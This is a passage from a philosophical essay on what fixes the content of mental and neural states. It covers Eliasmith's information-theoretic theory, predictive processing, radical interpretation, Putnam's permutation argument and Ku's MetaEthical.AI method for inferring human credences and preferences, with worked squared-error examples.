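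It is hard to decide what counts as a condition. Eliasmith suggests physical variables that relate the animal to its surroundings, such as distance and illumination, rather than the properties of the objects that sciences like biology recognise. But errors can also depend on an object's own properties. If a detector fires for all horses and all brown cows, whatever the light, then "horse or brown cow" mentions no condition and has higher mutual information than "horse". Eliasmith would accept at least some results of this kind. He says that someone who can never tell cats from dogs, and calls them all dogs, misrepresents cats by other people's standards but not by her own. That seems reasonable for a person with one concept for both animals, but it means that on his theory the detector makes an error only if it would get the same animal right under other conditions.

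Weissglass (2020) offers a more recent causal theory in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*. It also uses information theory and is meant to solve the problems of misrepresentation and disjunction together.

### Nearer causes

Eliasmith admits that a neuron's activity probably depends most strongly on the activity of the neurons that send signals to it. Taken literally, the hypothesis would therefore imply that most of the brain's activity is about the brain itself. To avoid this, he adds that a neural state can't be about something if the description of the brain's own computations already explains the dependence between the two. For example, this condition excludes the command that controls how fast the eyes move, but not the position of the eyes.

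The restriction may exclude too much. People can notice that their vision is blurred, which seems to involve one brain state being about another. Eliasmith allows this when the usual computational link is missing, as when someone watches a live scan of her own brain and thinks about a neural state she sees on the screen. But ordinary introspection presumably doesn't rely on anything like the scan, so this exception wouldn't cover it.

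The restriction also doesn't exclude causes that are outside the brain but nearer than the object, which is the distality problem again. When someone sees a dog, light travels from the dog to her eyes. Eliasmith points out that her neural state hardly depends on any particular photon. But it might depend on the whole pattern of light. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, implies that if the dog can affect the neurons only through the light, they carry at least as much average information about the light as about the dog.

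A dog can also affect the neurons through sound and smell, so their state can carry more information about the dog than about any one nearer cause, such as dog-like light. Suppose a dog is present half the time, and people see it on half of these occasions and only hear it on the others. A state that occurs whenever they see or hear a dog carries 1 bit about whether there is a dog, but only 0.31 bits about whether there is dog-like light. However, the state also carries 1 bit about whether there is "dog-like light or dog-like sound", and the theorem applies to this combination.

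Eliasmith anticipates this. He says we should still choose the dog, because it is the simpler candidate and the common source of the light and the sound. He adds that the state leads to further inferences, such as that the thing is vicious, which make sense for dogs but not for photons. These are good reasons, but they are about simplicity and use. Statistical dependence alone produces a tie at best here.

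### Which conditions to average over

The best weights for the two neurons depend on how often each value of x occurs. If the eyes stay between −0.5 and 0.5, the best φ falls from 0.81 to 0.51. With the new weights, the average estimate for an eye position of 0.6 is 0.31. The experimenter now reads the same firing rates as a different position, even though the neurons and the noise haven't changed.

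This is a consequence of Bayes' rule. To infer a stimulus s from a response r, we need to know how the neuron responds to each stimulus, and also how common each stimulus is:

p(s|r) = p(r|s) p(s)/p(r)

Eliasmith criticises neuroscientists for concentrating on p(r|s), the probability of a response given a stimulus the experimenter has chosen. The animal has to infer the stimulus from the response. But he acknowledges that a bad choice of stimuli will give a misleading estimate of the relationship between the two, and that the stimuli should ideally occur at their natural frequencies, which someone has to guess.

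The choice can affect the content as well as the weights. If an experimenter always moves an object past a fly at the same distance, the object's speed and the speed of its image on the retina are proportional, so a neuron's activity depends equally on both. She can separate them only by varying the distance. Eliasmith would say that the dependence exists in the world whether or not she measures it properly, and that showing a retina only dogs wouldn't make it represent dogs. But an average over all conditions still needs a weight for each one, and the fly's natural surroundings may differ between seasons or between this century and the last.

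Information theory normally assumes that a source is ergodic, which roughly means that a long enough sample will show its true probabilities. Isaac (2018) argues in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* that possible violations of this assumption suggest a new way to explain misrepresentation. The idea is attractive for explaining misrepresentation in an animal whose surroundings have changed, since its signals may carry information about different things before and after the change.

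### Whether the animal uses the decoder

So far, the experimenter has computed x_est. Eliasmith doesn't claim that neurons literally decode the signals they receive, although he mentions that their dendrites might. Suppose a receiving neuron should fire at a rate of 2x − 0.5. The experimenter could calculate x_est and substitute it for x in this formula. But if the connections from our two neurons have strengths of 2 and −2, which already include the decoding weights, the receiving neuron gets the same result without a separate calculation of x_est. When our two neurons fire at 0.8 and 0.2, the receiving neuron fires at 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7, which is the right rate for x = 0.6.

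Researchers can calculate the connections and firing patterns that a brain would need to compute some function of x, and compare these with what they find in the animal. A match is evidence that the animal uses x, whereas a decoder's success in the laboratory shows only that the information is available.

Eliasmith imagines a neural state that occurs whenever something blue is in view, but which the animal never uses to pick out blue things. An observer could use the state to detect blue, yet it would be odd to say that it means "blue" to the animal. So he holds that a state's content depends partly on what the rest of the nervous system does with it. The light-sensitive cones in the eye are a more realistic case. They carry most of what the brain finds out by looking at a dog, so a sufficiently complicated decoder might detect dogs from their activity alone, but it wouldn't follow that the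 cones represent dogs. The same question of whether a state represents what can be decoded from it arises for researchers who train probes on artificial neural networks.

### Estimates and credences

An estimate of 0.48 for the position of the eyes is different from a credence of 0.48. The squared error of the estimate measures how far it is from the true position, so if the true position is 0.6, an estimate of 0.5 is better than one of 0.4, even though both are false. For a given credence, the squared error depends only on whether the content is true, not on how close it is to the truth.

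The two coincide in a special case. Suppose we decode a truth value, which is 1 if there is a horse and 0 if there isn't. If the decoder can be any function of the neurons' activity, not just a weighted sum, the best estimate is the frequency with which there is a horse when the neurons are in that state. Because this frequency comes from the record of horses, as Marta's 0.8 came from the weather, it can't show whether the animal is overconfident, even though it looks like a credence.

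To have credences about a quantity, the animal needs more than an estimate of it. Suppose its neurons represent an object's speed as 5 degrees per second to the right. If the animal's uncertainty follows a bell curve centered on that estimate, with a standard deviation of 2.5 degrees per second, its credence that the object is moving right is about 0.98. If the standard deviation is 10, the credence is about 0.69, even though the estimate is the same. So a rule has to assign a whole distribution to each pattern of activity. For the distribution to be the animal's own, its spread should also affect what the animal does, for instance by making it rely less on an uncertain signal.

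Eliasmith notes that one can extend the method to represent uncertainty as well as a best guess by replacing each weight φ_i with a function of x. The weighted sum of firing rates is then a curve over the possible values of x. To be a probability distribution, this curve must never be negative and the area under it must be 1. Alternatively, some neurons could encode the mean of a bell curve and others its variance.

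Even this may not amount to representing probabilities. Wiese, in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, discusses a textbook case of Bayesian inference, in which someone combines a prior estimate μ with the average ē of n noisy samples. If the prior has variance τ² and each sample has variance σ², the new estimate is

(τ² ē + (σ²/n) μ)/(τ² + σ²/n)

A system can compute this without having any variable that stands for a probability. Our two noisy neurons are an example. The difference between their rates is a single sample with variance 0.08, and the prior mean and variance of x are 0 and 1/3, so the formula multiplies the sample by 0.81, which is the φ we found by minimising squared error. The resulting estimate is the exact Bayesian answer if x follows a bell curve, and otherwise the best answer that a weighted sum can give. The decoder allows correctly for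 uncertainty, but nothing in the two neurons varies with how uncertain the animal is.

### Predictive processing

In Eliasmith's theory, the experimenter minimises the squared error. According to predictive processing, a family of theories in neuroscience, the brain does something like this for itself. It uses its estimates of what is happening in the world to predict sensory signals, compares the predictions with the signals that arrive, and revises its estimates to reduce the difference. It also estimates how reliable the signals are, and gives more weight to errors in predicting the more reliable ones.

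The error that the brain reduces is the difference between two signals, and we can calculate it without assigning either signal a content in the outside world. Asking which contents make the brain's errors smallest may therefore not tell us what its states are about. Wiese explains this with the philosopher Frances Egan's distinction between mathematical and cognitive contents. When a cash register adds 1 and 1, its states have numbers as their mathematical contents. They also have cognitive contents, such as the prices of an apple and a pear, but the same calculation would be correct for any other goods at those prices. Wiese argues that the mathematics of predictive processing constrains the cognitive contents, and that specific models constrain them further, but that its general mathematical contents don't constrain them in any distinctive way.

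Small errors don't guarantee true contents either. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) describes someone who wakes in the night and sees a sinister figure in the corner. When she turns on the light, she sees that it is a pile of clothes on a chair. In the dark, the hypothesis of a figure explained her sensory signals very well, which is why her brain adopted it. To count that hypothesis as false, we again have to rule out that its content was about appearances.

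Pain and Mann combine two theories to explain what the brain's internal models and signals represent. They accept an existing proposal that the models represent the world by sharing its structure, much as a map does, except that the structure consists of causes and probabilities instead of distances. They apply Millikan's teleosemantics to the signals that pass between the models. A prediction represents a state of the world, and an error signal represents the discrepancy between the prediction and that state. They use the example of a rat that has learned to press a lever because food followed. On a theory of this kind, the rat's prediction of food would still be about food after an experimenter emptied the dispenser, because its content depends on what made the earlier presses successful.

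## A whole person interpreted from scratch

The researchers who recorded from the cricket's neuron already knew they were looking for the movement of a hair. Interpreting a whole person requires assigning contents to thousands of internal states at once, and philosophers have asked how someone could do this without knowing any of the contents in advance. Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, posed the problem about a man called Karl. Given all the physical facts about Karl, what does he believe, what does he want, and what do his words mean? These facts include the charge of every particle in Karl's body, his physical history, and which physical facts depend on which others. They exclude anything already described in terms of meaning or belief.

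Since the interpreter knows all of this, she needs the principles by which physical facts determine contents, not more evidence. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, compares asking what determines content with asking what makes the United Kingdom a state, which one can't answer by listing its kings and queens. You may be sure that your neighbour means dogs by "dog" and still wonder what makes this so. Interpretationists answer that she means dogs because she does so on the interpretation that makes the best overall sense of her. On their view, having a content consists in being assigned it by the interpretation that does best on some test, so an account of content has to specify the test.

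Lewis's two main requirements were that Karl should believe and want roughly what we would if we had lived his life, and that his beliefs and desires should make sense of his behaviour. An interpreter who has found these beliefs and desires can use the ones about speech to work out Karl's language. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) said he had put the problem too individualistically, because Karl is not the only one of his kind. What a state usually does in other people may bear on what it means in Karl.

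The second requirement uses expected utility, so Karl's choices can fit more than one set of credences, as Zynda pointed out. Suppose the interpreter has solved this problem and knows how strongly Karl holds each state.

### Truth, reasonableness and knowledge

Philosophers disagree about what the principle of charity requires. On the simple version of Davidson's principle, the interpreter should make as many of Karl's beliefs true as she can. Lewis, Richard Grandy and Robert Williams say instead that she should interpret Karl as reasonable. Grandy asks that Karl's beliefs and desires be connected with each other and with the world much as ours are. In a 2020 book, Williams says that the correct interpretation makes a person's actions most rational in the light of his experiences. Timothy Williamson thinks the interpreter should attribute as much knowledge to Karl as possible. In *Philosophical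 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* (2004), he rejects Davidson's principle and argues that it is in the nature of reference to maximise knowledge rather than truth.

These principles give different results for Marta on the evening when the sprinkler hit her window. The sprinkler reading makes her belief true, while the rain reading makes it reasonable, since drumming on a window is usually good evidence of rain. The rain reading also explains the umbrella. Neither reading gives her knowledge, because a belief about rain would be false and a belief about the sprinkler would be true only by luck, since the same drumming usually comes from rain.

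Squared error is a graded form of the first principle. If Karl has N beliefs, each with the same credence x, and an interpretation makes k of them false, the total squared error is

N(1 − x)² + k(2x − 1)

For any x above one half, this is lowest when k is lowest, so the interpreter will minimise the number of false beliefs. When credences differ, she may also choose an interpretation that makes several tentative beliefs false in order to make a confident one true. How Karl came to have the belief does not matter in either case.

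### Emanuel, Celia and Elsie

*Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization* (McGlynn 2012) quotes and discusses Williamson's main example against maximising truth. A man called Emanuel wrongly believes that he can tell people's characters and life histories from their faces. He looks at Celia, a stranger standing a few feet away, and forms detailed judgements about her life. None of them is true of Celia, but by coincidence they are all true of Elsie, a woman Emanuel has never seen or heard of. Emanuel also judges, correctly, that "she" is standing in front of him.

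Suppose Emanuel makes five judgements about her life, each with credence 0.9. If "she" refers to Celia, the total squared error is 5 × 0.81 = 4.05. If it refers to Elsie, the total is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. Including the judgement about where she is standing, also at 0.9, raises the totals to 4.06 and 0.86. An interpreter who minimises squared error will therefore conclude that Emanuel is thinking about Elsie. This is clearly wrong, because Emanuel has many beliefs about Celia, most of them false, and none about Elsie.

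If Emanuel had five perceptual beliefs like "she is standing in front of me", all at 0.9, the two readings would tie at 4.10, and with six Celia would win. Under the logarithmic score, one perceptual belief is enough if he is sufficiently sure of it. Each false judgement at 0.9 adds ln 9 more to the penalty than a true one, so he needs odds of more than 9⁵ to 1, or 59,049 to 1, that she is standing in front of him. But Williamson stipulates that the judgements about her life far outweigh the others. If Emanuel made two more judgements about her life, he would need odds of nearly five million to one, and it is hard to believe that who he is thinking about depends on whether his odds are that high.

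Interpretationists are usually holists, who assess interpretations of a whole person rather than of one word. McGlynn therefore considers whether the interpreter should look for a rule that covers all of Emanuel's uses of "she". He sets the point aside because it applies to Williamson's example as much as to his own. The rule "the person he is looking at" would make Emanuel wrong about the character of every stranger he meets. The rule "whoever in the world best fits what he thinks" would make him right whenever somebody fits. So considering more occasions would help Celia only if something other than accuracy ruled out the second rule.

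The obvious explanation is that Celia is causing Emanuel's judgements and Elsie isn't. Williamson accepts this but thinks it is incomplete. Not every causal link is suitable, and a purely causal theory does little to explain which ones are. We can also think about things that don't seem to cause anything, such as numbers. He suggests that causal links matter as channels for knowledge. If "she" refers to Celia, Emanuel knows that she is standing in front of him. If it refers to Elsie, most of his judgements are true, but he knows none of them, because he arrived at them by looking at someone else.

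### Reference without knowledge

Williamson also considers a version in which Emanuel knows Elsie and all these facts about her life. Reading "she" as Elsie now seems to give him more knowledge. Williamson replies that Emanuel's judgements still don't express that knowledge, because he bases them on Celia's face and not on what he knows about Elsie.

McGlynn doubts that knowledge explains whom someone is thinking about in such cases. Suppose Emanuel is looking at Celia in a mirror, and his only perceptual judgement is that she is standing in front of him. That judgement is false, so he has no knowledge on either interpretation, but he still seems to be thinking about Celia. McGlynn's more careful example is set in a drug trial. Jane has taken a hallucinogen and seems to see several people in her cubicle, but only one of them, Helen, is real. Jane knows that she is going to hallucinate, but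 she keeps her attention on Helen and correctly judges that she is beautiful and freckled and has green eyes.

McGlynn argues that Jane knows none of this. She has good reason to distrust her eyes. She could also easily have looked at one of the hallucinated figures instead, and Williamson holds that knowledge has to be safe, meaning that the person could not easily have been mistaken. Yet Jane is plainly thinking about Helen. Squared error does slightly better, since the three judgements, each held with credence 0.9, score only 0.03 if they are about Helen. But they would score the same if they were about any other beautiful, freckled woman with green eyes.

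Williamson might reply as he did to a similar example from M. G. F. Martin, in which someone looks at two identical pink objects and thinks "that is pink" about the one on the left. She would have knowledge whichever object she meant. Williamson suggests that she has opened a temporary mental file on the left-hand object, and that this file could carry knowledge about it even if it carries none now. McGlynn admits he can't find a counterexample to this weaker claim, but he thinks it lacks most of what made the original interesting. If reference requires only a potential channel for knowledge, it no longer follows that people's beliefs tend to be true, which is what Williamson wanted to establish against sceptics who think we systematically misapply everyday concepts.

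### A screen in place of a window

Emanuel's mistakes are his own fault, but a person can also be wrong because her evidence is misleading. Siantonas describes someone who mistakes a screen showing random weather for a window. Suppose instead that the screen shows a woman live pictures of a street in Bergen, while she lives in another city. For 100 days, her credence in rain is 0.9 when the street looks wet and 0.1 when it looks dry. The picture matches the weather outside her building on only 40 of those days.

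If her credences are about the weather outside, her average squared error is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49. If they are about Bergen, it is 0.01. Accuracy therefore favours Bergen. So does causal contact, because rain in Bergen darkens the picture. Knowledge probably favours it too, since she could not easily have been mistaken about Bergen by watching a live picture of it. Only the principle about reasonableness gives the intuitive answer, that her credences are about the weather outside. It is sensible to trust what looks like a window, and she takes an umbrella when she goes out, which would make no sense if her beliefs were about Bergen.

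Philosophers usually discuss a more extreme case, a brain in a vat that a computer feeds with signals like those of an ordinary life. The natural description is that the brain is wrong about nearly everything. But if it thinks "I am in Vienna", a charitable interpreter could say that its word "Vienna" refers to the part of the computer program that causes its thoughts about Vienna, and that the thought is therefore true. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, allows that a causal theory can excuse particular mistakes in this way, but points out that the brain may still make many others.

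Davidson welcomed the conclusion that massive error is impossible, because it answers the sceptic. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, took it as a reason to reject Davidson's principle. He argued that if interpretation were charitable by nature, sceptical worries about the external world or other minds would not even arise, which he thought absurd. McGinn seems right that a theory of content shouldn't settle the question so easily. Whether a brain in a vat is deceived depends on how someone has wired it up, but an interpreter who minimizes the squared error of its credences will tend to conclude that it isn't, however thorough the deception.

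### Swapping Billy and the Taj Mahal

The interpretations of Emanuel's beliefs had different scores, but Hilary Putnam showed that any interpretation has absurd-looking alternatives with the same score. He gave one version of the argument in an appendix to *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). In a simple illustration from PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument*, "cat" applies to cherries instead of cats, and the other words change meaning to compensate.

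Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, explains the method with Billy and the Taj Mahal. Let π be a rule that swaps these two and leaves everything else alone, so π(Billy) is the Taj Mahal, π(the Taj Mahal) is Billy, and π(x) = x for any other x. Starting from an ordinary interpretation, we build a twisted one in two steps. If a name ordinarily refers to d, it now refers to π(d). If a predicate ordinarily applies to the things in a set E, it now applies to the things in

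π(E) = {π(x) : x is in E}

On the twisted interpretation, "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "is running" applies to the Taj Mahal if Billy is running. So "Billy is running" is true on the twisted interpretation exactly when it is true on the ordinary one. In general, since π never sends two things to the same place,

d is in E if and only if π(d) is in π(E)

The same holds for relations if we apply π to both members of each pair. Sentences with "not", "and" or "or" keep their truth values because their parts do. "Everything is F" also keeps its truth value, because E contains everything exactly when π(E) does.

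The argument works whichever things are actually running. If the predicate applies to the things in E_w in a possible world w, the twisted predicate applies to the things in π(E_w) in that world, and every sentence keeps its truth value in every world. The swap is more complicated when some things exist in one world but not in another. We can apply one swap to all possible objects, but then we also need to twist the words for existence and "everything". Or we can use a separate swap for each world, but then "Billy" may refer to different things in different worlds. Vann McGee raised objections of this kind to the argument, and Williams answers with a proof that it works for a much richer language.

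If thoughts are made of concepts the way sentences are made of words, we can reinterpret Emanuel's thoughts in the same way. Here the rule swaps Celia and Elsie, and we can change the reference of "she", the predicates in his five judgements about her life, or both.

| "She" refers to | Predicates | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Celia | Ordinary | 4.05 |
| Elsie | Ordinary | 0.05 |
| Elsie | Swapped | 4.05 |
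| Celia | Swapped | 0.05 |

The second row is the interpretation that was wrongly favoured over the first. The third is a reinterpretation of Putnam's kind, in which Emanuel is thinking about Elsie but is as wrong about her as he was about Celia. The fourth has him thinking about the right person, and makes his judgements true by changing what he thinks about her.

Such a tie occurs under every score that uses only credences and truth values, including the logarithmic and spherical scores and any weighted version whose weights depend only on the worlds where a proposition is true. Calibration and coherence also stay the same, as does an observer's expected score, whatever probabilities she gives to the worlds. With ten objects to rearrange, there are 10!, or 3,628,800, possible rules, and only the rule that moves nothing is certain to leave every reference unchanged.

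Whether the tied interpretations assign different contents depends on what a proposition is. If a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, as some philosophers think, then the twisted interpretation assigns the same propositions as the ordinary one and differs only in what the parts of a thought refer to. If a proposition about Billy has Billy himself as a part, as others think, then the contents differ too. On either view, we can't use accuracy to determine who Emanuel is thinking about.

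### Contents that happen to be true together

Many contents also tie simply because they have the same truth value. If Marta has a state with credence 0.9, "it is raining" and "there is a red car outside" get the same score on any evening when both are true. Philosophers call two contents materially equivalent if they have the same truth value in the actual world, even if their truth values differ in other possible worlds.

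This tie is easier to break. The red car may be there on only four of the next ten rainy evenings. If the state occurs on all ten, "it is raining" still has an average squared error of 0.01, while the reading about the car has an error of 0.49. If the car is there every time, an observer can ask what Marta's state would have been without it. The two contents also have different logical relations to her other beliefs, and they explain different actions. None of these tests would distinguish the reading about Billy from the one about the Taj Mahal, because those two have the same truth value in every world where one might run the tests.

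Putnam's argument also has a more worrying form, which Lewis summarises as the claim that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory. If a set of sentences is consistent, some arrangement of objects makes them all true, and any world with enough objects contains the materials for a copy of that arrangement. So if the sentences Karl gives a credence above one half are jointly consistent with the negations of those he gives a credence below one half, and the world is large enough, then however foolish he is, some interpretation gives him the lowest squared error his credences permit.

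Consistency does impose some limits on accuracy. Suppose Karl is certain that exactly one of ten lottery tickets will win and, for each ticket, has a credence of 0.9 that it will lose. At least one of these eleven beliefs must be false, and his lowest possible total inaccuracy is 9 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.90. But this limit follows from the logical relations among Karl's beliefs, so we can't use it to judge whether they fit the world.

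### What could break the tie

Putnam used the argument against what he called metaphysical realism, on which even an ideal theory might be false. Davidson accepted the conclusion that there is no fact about what names refer to, at least when we consider them apart from whole sentences. W. V. Quine had also defended indeterminacy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the general lesson of indeterminacy this way: there can never be a single correct way to determine what someone means.

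Williams argues that accepting this creates a serious problem for inference. The swap can depend on the time, so that "Billy" refers to Billy in the morning and to the Taj Mahal in the afternoon, with the predicates changing to match. Every sentence still has the right truth value whenever someone uses it. But if a person thinks of one premise before lunch and the conclusion after it, there is no fact about whether he has used "Billy" for the same thing in both. Williams holds that good inference requires words to keep their reference over time, since otherwise we couldn't tell from the validity of a form of argument whether it was safe to reason that way. Accuracy scores would be the same whether or not the reference shifted, because each thought is scored separately.

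Lewis thinks that the world itself limits what our words can refer to. Some groups of things are natural, like bits of gold, and most are arbitrary, like the group containing a sparrow, a shoe and the coffee in a cup. Other things being equal, the better interpretation uses the more natural referents. He takes the properties that physics discovers to be the most natural of all. Cats and pencils are less natural, but we can define them from those properties in fewer steps than an utterly arbitrary class would need. In the terms of the squared-error proposal, one could look for the lowest value of

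S(g) + λU(g)

where U(g) measures how unnatural the interpretation's referents are and λ says how much this matters.

This penalty for unnaturalness counts against a predicate that applies to running things but with Billy and the Taj Mahal swapped. It may also help with the horse detector. "Horse or cow at night" has a squared error 0.08 lower than "horse", so "horse" would win if the disjunction's extra unnaturalness, multiplied by λ, exceeded 0.08. But nobody knows how to measure unnaturalness or λ, and Lewis admits that the terms of the trade-off are vague. He thinks this leaves some harmless indeterminacy, for example between rabbits and undetached parts of rabbits. Williams has argued elsewhere that Lewis's answer fails unless we accept a radical view on which high-level properties can be fundamental.

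Naturalness also doesn't help with Emanuel. Celia and Elsie are both people, so they are equally natural, and Elsie still scores 4 points higher. To rule out Elsie, we need something like causal contact, which would also rule out the Taj Mahal if Karl has only ever met Billy. Putnam replied to such proposals that a causal theory of reference is just more theory. If we add "names refer to what causes us to use them" to Karl's beliefs, the twisted interpretation can make that sentence true too, by twisting what "refers" and "causes" mean.

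Lewis answers that Putnam has misunderstood what a constraint is. A causal constraint requires Karl's word to have the right causal connection with its referent, not just that his sentence about causes come out true. This seems correct, and it applies equally to naturalness. It means that nobody can establish the constraint just by declaring how they intend to use their words, which Lewis takes to be the main lesson of the paradox. He isn't satisfied with a purely causal theory, because he thinks descriptions sometimes fix reference better than causes do. The woman with the screen shows that causes can also favour the wrong thing.

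Reasonableness breaks some ties between interpretations but not others. If "she" means Elsie, Emanuel is forming opinions about a woman's life by looking at a stranger, which is even less reasonable than reading character from faces. If he wants to avoid "her", he will walk away from Celia. But suppose being reasonable requires only having coherent credences and choosing the option with the highest expected utility. Both requirements concern the worlds in which propositions are true, so the twisted interpretation satisfies them whenever the ordinary one does. To rule it out, an interpreter needs a richer idea of what is reasonable to think on seeing Billy. Siantonas complains that Williams's theory leaves this unspecified, and worries that rationality may be too loose, and too dependent on what is inside the person's head, to determine what his thoughts are about.

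Knowledge faces a similar problem. A belief is safe if it, and others like it, would be true in nearby worlds where the person forms them in the same way. The swap preserves all of these truth values, so a belief about Billy and its twisted counterpart are equally safe. Williamson thinks knowledge requires more than safety, and he can say that nobody learns about the Taj Mahal by looking at Billy. This is plausible, but it relies on the causal connection that knowledge was supposed to explain. In his reply to Martin, he also appeals to the naturalness of the reference relation.

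### The best dispositions to know

Siantonas proposes a theory between those of Williams and Williamson. The correct interpretation of a person, he argues, is the one on which she is best disposed to know. It needn't give her the most knowledge on a particular occasion. His example is a railway passenger who could learn about trains from the timetable boards or by listening to the staff talk. The boards are the better source, even if they are sometimes wrong and the staff sometimes right. Between an interpretation on which she believes the boards and one on which she believes the staff, the first is therefore more likely to be correct. (He concedes that it would be difficult to describe a realistic case where an interpreter had to make exactly this choice.)

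Scoring her beliefs on a single day can favor a different interpretation from scoring them over the long run. Suppose the boards are right about 95% of trains and the staff about 80%, but this morning the boards are wrong about three trains out of five and the staff are right about all of them. If she has a credence of 0.9 in whatever her source says, her total squared error this morning is 2.45 if she believes the boards and 0.05 if she believes the staff. Her long-run average error per train, however, is 0.05 with the boards and 0.17 with the staff.

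So a defender of accuracy could borrow part of the idea and score a person's habits by how accurate they would make her over many occasions. This gives the right answer in the station case. But it doesn't help with Emanuel, because a habit of thinking about whoever fits his description would make him accurate on any number of occasions. Nor does it help with Billy and the Taj Mahal, where the scores are the same on every possible occasion. Siantonas can at least explain Emanuel's case, because looking at a person is a good way to get to know things about her, but not about somebody else.

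The theory also handles McGlynn's examples. Jane learns nothing in her cubicle, but attending to someone you can see is normally a good way to learn about them, so Jane's thoughts are about Helen. Siantonas connects this with Williamson's view that rationality consists in following dispositions that yield knowledge. A person can follow such a disposition and still form a belief that is false or true only by luck. The woman with the screen does this when she trusts what looks like a window, so the theory seems to allow her beliefs to be about the weather outside.

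For the same reason, Siantonas thinks a brain in a vat has plenty of beliefs about an external world, many of them false. He counts this as an advantage over Davidson's theory and over simply maximising knowledge. On his theory, the swamp creature, which has no history, has beliefs much like ours, whereas on standard teleosemantics it has none. He is less sure about what he calls the Vatbrain, a replica of a human brain that forms by chance in a vat already set up to deceive it. He tentatively attributes to it a limited range of beliefs about whatever the machine is simulating at the time.

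Whether a disposition is a good one can depend on how we describe it. The woman with the screen trusts windows in general, which is a good habit. She also trusts this particular screen, which is a bad guide to the weather outside but an excellent guide to Bergen. If she has never seen a real window, it is hard to say why the general description should take priority. McGlynn has a similar worry about one of his referees' proposal that reference depends on types of causal connection that normally give knowledge. We would need to know which type matters in each case, and if "normal" cases are just the ones where people get knowledge, the proposal is nearly trivial.

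The appeal to knowledge also makes the theory hard to test by calculation. Siantonas follows Williamson in treating knowledge as something we can't define in simpler terms, so no formula can replace squared error. An interpreter has to judge directly whether someone could know about the Taj Mahal by looking at Billy. Most people would judge this correctly, but the theory then takes for granted the connection between a thinker and an object that Lewis and the causal theorists were trying to describe.

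Unlike Lewis and Williams, Siantonas considers only what a person believes, and not whether her actions make sense. We learned a lot about Marta from what she did with her umbrella, and Siantonas accepts that actions are evidence of what someone believes, but he holds that the facts about belief fix the content. An interpreter who already knew every physical fact, including how Marta would have reacted in other circumstances, would have less need of that evidence. In some cases we may still have to choose between making someone's behaviour badly irrational and making one of her beliefs slightly so. Siantonas argues that this choice is misleading, because each concept occurs in many thoughts, so an interpretation that makes sense of the behaviour at one point will tend to make the person's beliefs much less reasonable elsewhere.

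## A physical system read as a reasoner

Lewis gave his interpreter every physical fact about Karl and some principles for interpreting him, but no procedure for deriving an interpretation from them. Two more recent projects try to make this step explicit for systems whose states and transitions we can describe completely. June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces a computer program meant to find the credences and preferences in a human brain. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives an equation that any assignment of credences to a system's states must satisfy. Neither project lists accuracy among its criteria, so we can compare the interpretations they allow with the ones that accuracy would select.

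### From brain states to decision states

Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, aims to specify an ethical goal for an AI, which first has to work out what people believe and value. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. The AI first identifies the structure of each brain's thinking, which Ku calls the syntax, and then determines what the thoughts are about.

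The structure is a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of credences and preferences instead of bare causal states. A mapping f assigns a decision state to each brain state. According to the outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, two routes from a brain state to a decision must always give the same result. We can let the brain run for one step and then translate the outcome, or translate first and let the algorithm run for one step. If T is the brain's transition rule, D is the algorithm's, and s is the sensory input, this means that

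f(T(b, s)) = D(f(b), s)

for every brain state b and every input s.

A tiny brain might have eight states, each combining a cell that is on or off with a clock that has four positions. Drumming turns the cell on, silence turns it off, and the clock advances one position at every step. If f ignores the clock, it maps the eight brain states to two decision states, "confident" and "doubtful", and the two routes always agree. But suppose f maps the brain to "confident" only when the cell is on and the clock is at 1 or 2. If the drumming continues, a confident brain at position 1 stays confident, but one at position 2 moves to 3 and becomes doubtful. No rule D can match both outcomes, because both brains start in the same decision state and receive the same input.

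Some uninteresting mappings also pass this test. We could give each of the eight brain states its own decision state, or give all eight the same one. Ku therefore adds four criteria for choosing the best algorithm. The first, compression, is that the algorithm should shorten the description of the brain's transition rule. The tiny brain's full table has 16 entries, one for each combination of state and input, while the table for "confident" and "doubtful" has only four. Giving every brain state its own decision state would leave all 16 entries. Another criterion, ambition, is that the algorithm should explain as much as possible. This counts against using a single decision state, which needs only two entries but explains nothing the brain does.

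The remaining criteria concern the kind of agent that the algorithm describes. The agent's credences should be probabilistically coherent and should cohere with its causal models. The agent should also be instrumentally rational, so that its decisions serve its preferences, including higher-order preferences about what to value or how to decide. Marta's preference for staying dry guides her decision about the umbrella, and a higher-order preference might guide a decision about whether to care so much about getting wet.

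Ku's introduction describes the method as maximising charity. Judging by the outline, this charity is closer to Lewis's, which interprets people as reasonable, than to the simple version of Davidson's, which interprets their beliefs as true. None of the four criteria compares the brain's credences with the facts, although Ku says in a separate discussion of whether consciousness exists that we need a compelling reason to interpret someone as talking falsely nearly all the time. A forum reader reported seeing something about mean squared error in Ku's code but couldn't tell what it was for. Squared error is not among the criteria in the outline, so this report gives us no reason to think that Ku chooses contents by accuracy.

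The criteria may also fail to determine the agent's exact credences. As we saw with Marta's preferences, a credence of 0.8 in rain fits the same choices as a credence of 0.4 with different utilities. Both interpretations are coherent and instrumentally rational. Their algorithms also have the same number of states, so compression and ambition probably don't help much in choosing between them.

Compression also poses a practical difficulty. Ku measures it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which no general method can calculate exactly. She suggests using a finite approximation. The rest of Ku's program should be computable in principle, though she acknowledges that it might take an absurdly long time.

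### Contents that begin with sensations

In the second stage, Ku starts with sense data that refer to their own occurrence. If the drumming on the window puts Marta into a certain sensory state, the content of that state is just that the state is occurring. Ku then uses logical and causal relations to build these into other contents, like "this sensation without that one" or "the cause of this and that sensation".

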